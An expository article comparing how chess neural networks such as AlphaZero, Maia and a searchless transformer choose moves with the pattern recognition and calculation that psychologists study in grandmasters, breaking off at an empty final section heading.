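# Chess-Playing Neural Networks Compared with Grandmaster Cognition

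## How people and networks choose a chess move

Chess-playing neural networks are programs that learn from examples how to judge positions and pick moves, instead of following rules of good play that a programmer wrote. The best known is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero explores thousands of future positions before each move, and nearly all strong chess programs do something similar. But a network can also calculate a move directly from the current position, without exploring future ones, and some networks now play strong chess this way. People often call this ability "intuition", the word they also use for a grandmaster's quick sense that a move is right. (Grandmaster is the highest title of FIDE, the international chess federation.) Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, credits AlphaZero with an ability to evaluate a position intuitively, like a human.

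Human intuition in chess means choosing or judging a move quickly, without consciously working through variations, which are sequences of possible moves and replies. Calculation means deliberately working through those variations in the head. Search is a program's explicit exploration of future positions before it picks a move. When a network plays without search, "intuition" is only a label for how it chooses moves until tests show whether the process resembles human intuition.

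As Ciancarini and Pareschi recount in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), the psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how expert players arrive at a move, and William Chase and Herbert Simon later stressed how much experts rely on recognising patterns. Claude Shannon, writing about computers in 1950, divided the choice of a move into searching the tree of possible continuations and evaluating positions. His division is still the easiest way to compare how a person, a conventional program and a network choose a move.

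### One position

Klein illustrates the two jobs with a well-known attacking pattern, the Greek gift. White's bishop captures the pawn on h7, beside Black's castled king, and gives check. The king takes the bishop, and a knight moves to g5 with another check (1.Bxh7+ Kxh7 2.Ng5+). Giving up a bishop for a pawn works in Klein's position because White either checkmates or wins material whatever Black does, but it fails in many positions that look almost the same.

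A grandmaster has met this pattern many times, so 1.Bxh7+ is likely to come to mind at a glance. The grandmaster then calculates where the king can run and whether Black can bring a defender back in time. Manuals recommend listing candidate moves and working through each in turn. Klein doubts that people do this, and suspects that they jump between lines, forget candidates and finally decide by instinct. Either way, they examine few moves compared with a conventional chess program, or engine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's public summary of the project, put the number at hundreds per decision for a grandmaster and tens of millions for an engine.

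The "classical" engine depends on that volume. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish in 2016 evaluated a position by adding up weighted features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Such a formula gives White a small edge at most in the Greek gift position, since material is level. So the engine generates moves, replies and replies to those replies, evaluates the positions where it stops, and works backwards on the assumption that each side always takes its best option, a rule called minimax. Alpha-beta pruning shortens the search by dropping a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative already found. Once the search is deep enough to reach the checkmates and the won material, the engine ranks 1.Bxh7+ first without any stored idea of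 a Greek gift.

Stockfish dropped its handwritten evaluation formula in favour of a neural network in version 16.1. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) still classes it with the classical engines because its core search has stayed largely the same.

When a neural network chooses a move on its own, no search program tries out 1.Bxh7+ or the replies to it. The network receives the position as numbers and uses a fixed sequence of arithmetic to turn them into a score for each legal move. If training has gone well, 1.Bxh7+ gets a high score. The arithmetic may use information about future moves, which researchers call look-ahead, but the chosen move alone doesn't show whether it does.

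### Inside the network

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of its input numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, called parameters, which stay fixed during play. The numbers that the layers produce for a position are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. A forward pass through a given network takes the same amount of arithmetic for an obvious recapture as for a Greek gift sacrifice, whereas a person can spend twenty minutes thinking about the sacrifice.

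AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most mark where one type of piece stands, in the current position or one of the seven before it; the rest hold information such as castling rights and repetitions. The network's layers are convolutional, so each combines information from neighbouring squares, and information spreads across the board layer by layer. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Its input is the position written as a string of 77 symbols, and each of its 16 layers can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The largest version has about 270 million parameters.

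AlphaZero's network takes a position, s, and produces two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s). The policy, p, gives each legal move a probability. The network produces a number for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving), then ordinary program code sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. The value, v, estimates the expected result, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value of 0.4 could therefore mean 40 per cent wins and the rest draws, or 70 per cent wins and 30 per cent losses.

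A program can play chess using either the network's policy output or its value output. With the policy, it runs the network once and plays the most probable move. With the value, it runs the network on the position after each legal move and chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This takes roughly 30 passes in a typical position and looks only one move ahead, so it is barely a search.

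Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a network's activations contain. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, fitted on many positions to test whether it can recover a piece of information, such as whether the king is in danger. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it to choose a move.

### How search uses policy and value

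The full version of AlphaZero combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of future positions through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network runs one forward pass to produce a value and a policy for that position. The search includes the value in the average of every move along the path and uses the policy to choose which continuations later simulations try first. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

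In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the work, Silver, Hubert and colleagues follow this procedure through a position from a game against Stockfish, with snapshots from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search explored the pawn move 30.c6, but AlphaZero eventually played another, 30.d5. The full system's move depends on many forward passes and the rule that combines them, so it is poor evidence of what the network would have chosen alone.

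Minimax passes the most extreme evaluation up the tree, errors included, while Monte Carlo tree search averages evaluations, so the network's errors partly cancel. The policy also makes the search selective. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, which Silver and colleagues call arguably the more humanlike approach. Its selectivity may be humanlike, but AlphaZero still examines tens of thousands of positions per move, while a grandmaster examines hundreds.

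### What the networks learn from

Training adjusts a network's weights to bring its outputs closer to a target, and the choice of target greatly affects any comparison with people.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained Maia to predict the moves that human players made in games on Lichess, a free online chess site. Maia uses the policy alone, with no tree search. It has nine versions, one for each band of playing strength from 1100 to 1900 on the site's scale. The training target is the human move regardless of its quality, so if players in the 1100 band usually blunder in some position, the blunder is the right answer for the 1100 version.

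AlphaZero learned by self-play, starting from random weights and the rules of the game. It played both sides, choosing every move by tree search, and training then reduced the quantity

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, and the first term shrinks as the value gets closer to it. π is the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the second term shrinks as the policy gets closer to those shares. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. The policy thus learns to give in one pass the answer that the search needed hundreds of passes to find (800 simulations per move during training), and the improved policy makes the next search better. Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games over nine hours. Klein compares this process to a player studying their own games for mistakes. The comparison is partly fair, but a person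 playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is AlphaZero's open-source counterpart.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on a chess engine's evaluations. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. The human games supplied only the positions. In the main version, the network receives a position and one candidate move and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest prediction. Stockfish searches to make each estimate, so the network is trained to reproduce the result of a search that it does not carry out itself.

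None of these targets is pure intuition in the psychological sense. AlphaZero's policy and the transformer both learned from the results of search. Maia's targets came from people who usually had 3 to 15 minutes for the whole game and could calculate when they wanted to. None of the nine Maia versions was trained to imitate grandmasters.

### What a rating measures

Claims that a network plays "at grandmaster level" rest on Elo ratings, numbers that predict results between players. The usual formula, which the Irish Chess Union gives in its *Basic Rating Formulae*, is

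E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a player rated 200 points higher, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E comes to 1/1.316, or 0.76. The conversion table of FIDE (2023) has the same figure. After each game the rating moves in proportion to the gap between actual and expected score. For a player who has reached 2400, FIDE's multiplier is 10, so the favourite in this example gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

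Chess ratings are meaningful only as differences within one pool of players. FIDE's standard ratings come from long games, in which each player must have at least two hours if either is rated 2400 or higher. Lichess uses a different rating system, Glicko-2, and keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play. It states in *Chess rating systems* that its ratings can't be compared directly with those from FIDE or other servers, and that they are often higher. Chess engines have their own rating lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Chess960, a form of chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled at the start, and at 3829 for the related Chess324. Ratings on a single site can also vary with the type of opponent. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues reached 2895 on Lichess against humans but 2299 against other programs.

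### Three kinds of likeness

Two players with the same rating can play very different moves, because ratings are based on results. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg argue that, in decisions generally, a person and a program may be right equally often and still decide very differently case by case. Choosing the same moves in the same positions is therefore a stricter standard than equal strength. It is usually measured by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top choice is the move the human played.

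Likeness of representation means that two players encode a position in similar terms. A grandmaster may see that a king is unsafe, and a linear probe may recover something close to "king safety" from a network's activations. Both then have the concept of king safety, where a concept is a unit of chess knowledge that a person can name or a network may encode. The two could still choose different moves if one gives king safety more weight relative to a pawn than the other does.

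Likeness of process means that people and networks go through similar steps from position to move. They would need to be alike in what they do first, whether they consider variations, and how their effort grows with difficulty. This likeness is the hardest of the three to establish, and strong moves are weak evidence for it. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of chess studies and did not count high move quality alone as a sign of look-ahead or planning.

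Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue shows why the caution is sensible. In the first game, as Klein retells it, Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move, and Kasparov's team concluded that the machine must have calculated a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's developers, a bug caused the move.

Two systems can even agree on every move while finding it in almost entirely different ways. An endgame tablebase stores the best moves for positions with very few pieces, usually six or fewer, computed in advance by working backwards from positions where the game is over. If only one move wins in such an ending, a program with the tablebase looks it up, while an engine without the tablebase searches through replies until it finds the same move. Their move-matching accuracy on these positions could be 100 per cent, although only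 the engine searched during the game.

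## Pattern recognition and calculation in human grandmasters

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how grandmasters think. Nearly all of them accept that strong players both recognise patterns and calculate, but they disagree about how much each contributes to a grandmaster's strength and about what recognising a pattern involves.

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who helped found artificial intelligence, held that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in long-term memory, and that information includes an answer. People recognise a friend's face in the same way, at once and without being able to explain how. Chase and Simon (1973) applied the idea to chess masters in *Perception in Chess*. After years of practice, masters find moves through fast, unconscious perception that once required slow, conscious reasoning,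 so a master who claims to "see" the right move is describing the experience accurately.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, agreed that experts usually act without reasoning, but he rejected Simon's view of what they perceive. In the account he developed with his brother Stuart, beginners apply rules to individual features, such as the number of pieces each side has left. Experts, they argued, no longer rely on these rules or features. They see the position as a whole, without assembling it from stored parts, and respond to its similarity to other whole positions.

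If Simon was right, researchers should be able to find the parts, measure their size and count how many a player can hold in mind. Dreyfus's account gives no reason to expect boundaries between parts. It also doesn't easily explain how experts judge sacrifices like the Greek gift, which can work in one position and fail in a nearly identical one because of a single defender. Dreyfus could answer, perhaps correctly, that the two positions don't look alike to an expert, but that leaves open how the expert tells them apart, which is what Simon was trying to explain.

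### Thinking aloud

De Groot showed players a chess position and had them think aloud while they chose a move. His participants were six grandmasters, four candidate masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands and ten other players of strong to average club level (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2024, *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*). Few later studies have included as many grandmasters.

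The grandmasters mentioned about as many moves as the weaker players and calculated only slightly deeper, if at all, but they found good moves sooner. According to Chase and Simon, masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, while weaker players spend much of their time on the consequences of bad moves. If stronger players choose better moves with much the same calculation, their advantage probably arises before they calculate, in how they perceive the position.

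De Groot reached that conclusion by elimination, because thinking aloud captures calculation far better than recognition. A player can easily report "if the bishop takes, the king takes back". But perception in chess, as Chase and Simon point out, is too fast for players to describe accurately, and they probably can't observe it through introspection at all.

About seventy years later, Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated the experiment with two positions. Their players were six grandmasters, five international masters (the title below grandmaster), six experts (rated roughly 2000 to 2199 in the American system) and five Class A players (roughly 1800 to 1999). The grandmasters and international masters calculated faster than the others, and players at all these levels calculated substantially faster than those in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues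 still found that the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. But the difference in speed matters because a faster player can examine more moves in the same time.

### Real boards and random boards

De Groot also tested what strong players take in at first sight. He showed a position for about five seconds, then asked the player to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a Class A player and a beginner, so their evidence about strong players comes from one person, who was not a grandmaster.

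| Real positions, after one five-second look | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegames with 24 to 26 pieces | about 16 correct | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgames with 12 to 15 pieces | about 8 correct | about 7 | about 4 |
| Puzzle positions from master games | 81% correct | 49% | 33% |

Chase and Simon added the puzzle positions because their master had performed well below de Groot's. The first set included positions in the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of being unable to get the "sense" of them. With the calmer puzzle positions, most of the gap disappeared.

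Chase and Simon also showed the three players boards with the pieces placed at random. Playing strength made no difference on these boards, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. A better general memory should have helped the master on random boards too, so Chase and Simon concluded that the master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Later experiments found that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) argues that the theory predicts this. Someone who knows tens of thousands of chunks will find a few of them even in a random arrangement.

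The master's score for recalling real positions probably reflects some informed guessing as well as memory. De Groot pointed out that players could get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right just by setting up an average position from master games, while the Class A player scored only 34 per cent on the first set of middlegames. Chase and Simon noticed that their master in particular sometimes seemed to be working out where a piece ought to stand.

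To find out where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon had the players copy positions that stayed in view, and assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces the player placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds and tended to be related: one defended the other, they stood on neighbouring squares, or they shared a colour or type. When the player looked again between two pieces, such relations were not much more common than expected by chance. Pauses of more than two seconds in the memory task divided the pieces in much the same way, so Chase and Simon could use them as chunk boundaries.

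By this measure, the master's first chunk in a middlegame contained 3.8 pieces on average, the Class A player's 2.6 and the beginner's 2.4, as the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that short-term memory would hold the same number of chunks for everyone, but the master recalled 7.7 per position, compared with 5.7 for the Class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon acknowledged that this went against their hypothesis and suggested that the master had either organised chunks into a larger structure or filled in gaps by reconstruction.

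Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings with their surroundings, or clusters of pieces of one colour. Some chunks were more abstract. Chase and Simon identified 18 strong attacks in the positions, mostly against the king, and in 11 of them the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces into the same chunk. These pieces were connected by their common target, as in the Greek gift.

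Studies outside the memory laboratory also suggest that experts perceive relations between pieces. In eye-tracking experiments that Küchelmann and colleagues review, experts looked at the empty squares between pieces more than weaker players did. In their own experiment, players had to find checkmates in one to six moves on a real board. The experts looked at fewer points overall, but more often at the squares that mattered. In *The geometry of expertise*, Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2014) compared three-minute online games between players rated above 1900 with games between players rated 1000 to 1400. The weaker players more often replied with a piece within three and a half squares of the opponent's last move, while the stronger players more often used a piece further away. This fits the idea that stronger players see connections across the whole board. It fits Dreyfus's account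 as well as Simon's, since it doesn't show how players store what they see.

### From a pattern to a move

Simon's account also has to explain how a chunk leads to a move, because remembering where pieces stand isn't enough to win games. In the version that Gobet and Simon defend, a chunk is the "if" part of a rule, and the "then" part is a move worth considering.

1. The player looks at the squares around Black's king, and the pieces there match a chunk in long-term memory. A label for the chunk goes into short-term memory, which has room for about seven. The details stay in long-term memory, where the player can retrieve them quickly.
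2. The chunk triggers its rule, and 1.Bxh7+ comes to mind. The player hasn't compared it with other moves yet.
3. The player imagines the sacrifice and the king's capture of the bishop. This imagined position goes through the same process of recognition as the real one. A king on h7 and a knight that can reach g5 form another familiar pattern, so 2.Ng5+ comes to mind.
4. The player carries on in this way until a position is clear enough to judge, then decides whether to play the sacrifice or try another move.

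Grandmasters use pattern recognition at every step of calculation to select the few continuations they examine. People examine far fewer positions than an engine does, so that selection has to be very good.

If rules like these guide the choice of moves, players should sometimes choose a familiar idea over a better one. Gobet and Simon cite an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which players tended to choose a longer, standard checkmate when a shorter but unusual one was available. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) describes related experiments in which the first move to come to mind was not the best. Players sometimes chose that move, but they could also suppress it and find the better one.

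Recognition should also be weaker in unfamiliar positions. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reports that players did much worse with positions from openings they didn't play than with those from their own openings. In both recalling positions and choosing moves, the drop was about one standard deviation in skill, enough to bring a grandmaster down to the level of a master. A general ability to calculate should carry over from one opening to another, so this is good evidence that much of a grandmaster's strength comes from specific knowledge.

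Estimates of how much knowledge a master needs are indirect, because they come from computer simulations of the recall task. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin arrived at 10,000 to 100,000 chunks in 1973, and 50,000 became the usual figure. Gobet and Simon later proposed as many as 300,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding, the main critic of the chunking theory, thought that even 50,000 was too many. A player would need fewer chunks if each one recorded only how its pieces stand in relation to each other, because the same chunk could then be used anywhere on the board. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon tested whether chunks also record location by showing players mirror images of positions. Recall got worse, although the relations between the pieces were the same, so chunks seem to include location.

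In the theory, learning a chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate, learning 50,000 chunks would take about 110 hours of uninterrupted study, and 300,000 would take about 670 hours. Neither figure is implausible for someone who has studied chess for years.

### Why chunks were too small

Gobet and Simon came to accept that the original theory underestimated both the speed of storage in long-term memory and the size of chunks.

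According to Chase and Simon, a player who has seen a board for five seconds remembers it as a handful of labels in short-term memory, each standing for a chunk of pieces. A distracting task immediately afterwards should displace these labels, but *Five Seconds or Sixty?* notes that such tasks have little effect on chess masters' recall. Masters can also recall several boards seen one after another. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players ranging from Class A to grandmaster up to five positions, for five seconds each. Seven chunks of six pieces would hold 42 pieces, fewer than two full middlegame positions. The percentage of pieces recalled fell with each additional board, but the experts still remembered more than the theory predicted.

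One of Holding's objections was that chunks of at most six or seven pieces could hardly contain the ideas on which masters base their plans. He added that most of the chunks consisted of pawns, and that pawn formations suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon rejected the point about pawns, arguing that players can infer from a pawn formation where the other pieces belong. They conceded that Chase and Simon had underestimated chunk size, partly because players picked up the pieces by hand, and a hand can hold only so many. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, the chunks of masters and grandmasters reached up to seventeen pieces on average.

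To explain these results, Gobet and Simon proposed that frequently encountered chunks develop into templates. A template has a fixed core of pieces that are always present, plus slots for whatever varies. For a common opening, the core might contain the pawn formation and the castled king, with a slot for a bishop that sometimes stands on e2 and sometimes on d3. Learning a new chunk takes several seconds, but filling a slot takes only a fraction of a second. A player who recognises the template can therefore store most of an unfamiliar board in long-term memory almost at once. Distraction then does little harm to recall, and a second or third board need not displace the first.

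Templates should also help with calculation. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet suggests that players can use them to quickly store the results of their calculation and to think in terms of types of position as well as single moves. Templates may also make up for details that fade from the player's mental picture of the board.

The revised theory is closer to Dreyfus's view than the original was, because a unit of seventeen pieces covers most of a middlegame position, but it still divides the position into fixed and variable parts. Grandmasters cannot settle the matter by reporting that they see the board as a whole, because Chassy and Gobet consider chunks and templates unavailable to conscious inspection. Expert memory may also involve more than stored arrangements of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by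 David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that high-level strategic knowledge accounts for part of experts' advantage. An expert can recognize the same strategic character in two positions that share no visible pattern.

### The case for calculation

Holding also doubted de Groot's finding that grandmasters calculate no more than weaker players. Most of de Groot's analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters. Chassy and Gobet point out that candidate masters are themselves rated 600 points above the average player, which by the Elo formula gives them an expected score of about 97 per cent against such a player. Both groups could therefore calculate equally well even if skill at calculation was what had raised them so far above the average. Later studies that included weaker players found that stronger players calculate more, although in some of these studies grandmasters and international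 masters calculated much less than masters.

The choice of position probably explains much of this confusion. De Groot's finding rested on a single, relatively simple position, and a grandmaster who sees the answer to a simple problem has no reason to keep calculating. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions in *Adaptive expert decision making* and found that stronger players calculated deeper, faster and through more positions. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. They argued that previous research had "vastly underestimated" what experts can do. Campitelli and colleagues mention a grandmaster in another study who looked as far as 40 plies ahead, or 20 moves by each side.

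*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites work by van Opheusden and colleagues as evidence that experts plan deeper. That work modelled people's choices in a variant of four-in-a-row, a much simpler game than chess. It supports a general link between practice and depth of planning, but it can't show how much a chess grandmaster relies on calculation or recognition.

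Holding's theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), put calculation at the centre. He argued that recognition could explain only the first moves that come to mind in the position on the board. A 1982 experiment by Holding and Reynolds seemed to support him. Players from novices to experts saw random positions for a few seconds and tried to recall them, then looked for the best move. Skill made no difference to recall, but the better players chose better moves, so they apparently had an advantage even without familiar patterns to recognise.

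Gobet and Simon replied that the recall test covered only the position a player calculates from, whereas recognition also works on the positions imagined during calculation. A random arrangement may well lead to something familiar after a few moves. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can credit almost any success in calculation to unmeasured patterns. Their criticism of SEEK is stronger. Holding supposed that masters quickly identify a goal and calculate selectively around it, but he proposed no mechanism for finding the goal or deciding which moves to leave out, whereas chunks and templates provide one.

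By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Gobet and Simon accepted that professional play requires calculation, and Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players switch between methods depending on the task.

### What fast games can show

Fast games are another way to separate recognition from calculation. If a grandmaster's strength lies mainly in recognition, losing most of the thinking time should weaken their play only slightly.

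Burns examined blitz tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) report in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* that players' rankings by blitz results accounted for 64 to 81 per cent of the variance in their rankings by standard rating, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. Burns concluded that differences in skill depend largely on fast, intuitive processes.

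The strong correlation between performance in blitz and slow games doesn't show that calculation contributes nothing, because a correlation compares players with one another and can stay high when all of them get worse. If four players make 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious mistakes per hundred moves in slow games, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 in blitz, their blitz error rates account for all the variance in their slow ones. Yet every player makes twice as many mistakes with less time to think.

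Players can also calculate in blitz. Chang and Lane challenged Burns's assumption that they have little or no time to do so in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016), which compared players rated 2300 to 2397 with players rated 1600 to 1699. Both groups, but especially the stronger one, saved up time and spent it on selected moves. The stronger players blundered less, and their blunders tended to involve deeper calculation. If quick and accurate calculation helps in both blitz and slower chess, it contributes to the high correlation between them. The remaining 19 to 36 per cent of the variance isn't a measure of calculation either, since luck and the small number of games in a tournament also affect the ranking.

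Studies that compare the same players with more and less time are more informative. Calderwood and colleagues did this with three masters and three much weaker players, and found that the weaker players' moves got worse in blitz while the masters' did not. But a chess expert rated the moves subjectively, and the ratings did not distinguish the two groups even in the slow games, which the masters should have won almost every time. Ratings that miss such a large difference in skill could easily miss the effect of time pressure on a master.

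Gobet and Simon used the results of a stronger player, Garry Kasparov. When he played several masters or grandmasters at once, and so had much less time for each move, he performed at a rating of 2646, compared with 2750 in normal games. They considered this decline slight and took it as evidence for pattern recognition. Critics objected that a drop of this size would have moved the world's best player down to about 60th place. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2750 would be expected to score about 65 per cent against one rated 2646. Both readings have some support, since Kasparov was clearly worse with less time but still played like a very strong grandmaster.

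Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in a tactical position while thinking aloud, then compared the first move each player mentioned with the final choice. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194, well below grandmaster level, and the weaker group averaged 1836. In easy positions, the stronger players stuck with their first move 73 per cent of the time and the weaker players 50 per cent. In difficult positions, the figures fell to 22 and 25 per cent. Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones according to computer evaluation, especially in the harder positions.

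These results suggest that a strong player's first idea is often good enough in easy positions but rarely in hard ones. They don't prove that the first idea was the player's intuitive choice. A player may mention a forcing move first because it is natural to check, while already suspecting that another move is better.

Vidulich and Tsang compared the slow and blitz games of twenty grandmasters, rated from 2540 to 2812, who played in both the main tournament and the blitz event at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999. The players averaged about three minutes per move in the slow games and seven and a half seconds in blitz. The researchers used a chess engine to measure how much worse each move was, in pawns, than the best one available. In slow games, about 20 per cent of moves were inferior to the engine's choice, by about one pawn on average, which gives a loss of 0.20 pawns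 per move. In blitz, the loss rose to 0.38 pawns per move, and eighteen of the twenty players did worse than in their slow games.

Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition isn't the primary basis of expertise, but their data firmly establish only that the world's best players lose a good deal of accuracy when they can't think for long. A comparison among grandmasters can't show how much of the gap between a grandmaster and an amateur comes from calculation. The result is also consistent with Gobet and Simon's 1998 theory, in which recognition gives only a first approximation and professional play needs calculation as well.

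### Choosing when to calculate

A player who can use both recognition and calculation has to judge when recognition is enough. Russek and colleagues studied this judgement in more than 12 million games from Lichess, with players of widely varying strength. For each position they had Stockfish choose a move after looking one ply ahead, as a stand-in for a choice without calculation. They then had it search to a depth of 15 plies and treated the result as the truth. The benefit of calculating was

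ΔU = U(deep move) − U(shallow move)

where U is the deep search's evaluation, converted into a probability of winning. If the shallow choice leaves a player with a 40 per cent chance and the deep choice with 60 per cent, the benefit is 0.2. If both searches choose the same move, it is zero.

Players took longer over positions where the benefit was greater, at all eleven time settings. They thought about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was 0, and about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. Players also thought longer when the two searches agreed on the move but the evaluations of the alternatives were uncertain, which is sensible because players can't know before calculating whether their first idea is right.

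The one-ply search is a crude substitute for human intuition. In the Greek gift position, it would probably detect only the loss of a bishop for a pawn, so the benefit of calculating would look large, whereas a grandmaster would think of the sacrifice at once. Russek and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the search with a model trained to imitate weaker players, but that model doesn't capture a grandmaster's intuition either. They also make no claim about how players sense that a position deserves more thought, an ability that may itself be a form of recognition.

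World champions show the same selectiveness. In a second study, Vidulich and Tsang analysed 11 world championship matches involving seven champions, with records of the time spent on each move. The players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. They averaged more than six minutes per move between moves 11 and 20, but less than two minutes per move over the last five moves before the deadline. Their errors increased as the deadline approached, then fell sharply after move 40, when they received more time and slowed down again.

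For most of the game, the world champions' fast moves, those that took less than a minute, were more accurate than their slow ones. They seem to have moved quickly when the position allowed it and kept their time for harder decisions. Just before the deadline, when the clock forced them to move quickly, the pattern reversed and their fast moves became the less accurate ones.

A fast move isn't necessarily intuitive. Early in the game, a player may be repeating memorised moves. Chassy and Gobet estimate from 76,562 games that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each useful in only one position. Later, a player can calculate while the opponent is thinking, so if the opponent makes the expected move, a reply that takes five seconds on the clock may be the result of ten minutes of calculation.

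## Networks that play at grandmaster strength without search

A network that plays without search can't prepare its reply while the opponent is thinking. Ruoss and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, showed in 2024 that such a network can still play strongly. They first called their paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* and later renamed it after its method, "amortized planning", which is easier to define than the network's playing level.

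### From a position to a move

The training positions came from Lichess games of February 2023, about 530 million of them once the researchers had removed duplicates. Stockfish scored every legal move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score, c, into a percentage chance of winning:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

An equal position counts as a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of one pawn as 59 per cent. Any forced checkmate counts as 100 per cent, however many moves it takes.

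A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. Here the first 64 tokens describe the squares of the board, with a letter for each piece and a full stop for each empty square. Thirteen more give the side to move, the castling rights, any possible en passant capture and two move counters. Another token identifies the candidate move from 1,968 possibilities. The input does not specify how a bishop moves or which squares are adjacent, so the network has to learn both from the examples.

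The output isn't a single percentage. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained the network to give every bin a probability. They also spread each training target over the neighbouring bins, so that a near miss costs less than a wild guess. To score a move, the program multiplies the win percentage of each bin, w, by its probability, p, and adds up the results:

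Q = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p₁₂₈w₁₂₈

Suppose, to simplify, that the network assigns a probability of 0.7 that the Greek gift sacrifice 1.Bxh7+ is worth 90 per cent and 0.3 that it is worth 40 per cent. The move's score is the weighted average, 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75. If the best alternative scores 55, the program plays the sacrifice, whereas a player with the same doubts would first calculate whether it works.

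### Paying for search in advance

In amortized planning, researchers run the search once, before the network plays a game, which spreads the computation over all its later games. At 50 milliseconds each, Stockfish's 15.3 billion evaluations take 766 million seconds, or a little over 24 years if they run one after another. After training, the largest network needs 57 milliseconds per move on average, while Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds each.

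The training is useful only if the network can evaluate positions that Stockfish never scored, because new games soon diverge from old ones. In 1,000 Lichess games from the following month, 14.7 per cent of the positions also occurred in the training data, mostly in the opening, so a table of memorised scores would not help with the rest.

The network is still much weaker than Stockfish, which produced the evaluations it was trained on. In the researchers' own tournament, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, which by the Elo formula gives the network an expected score of about 9 per cent in games between them. Better evaluations might not have helped much. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a smaller network on evaluations that had taken Stockfish ten times as long, its puzzle results didn't improve.

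### Puzzles, size and data

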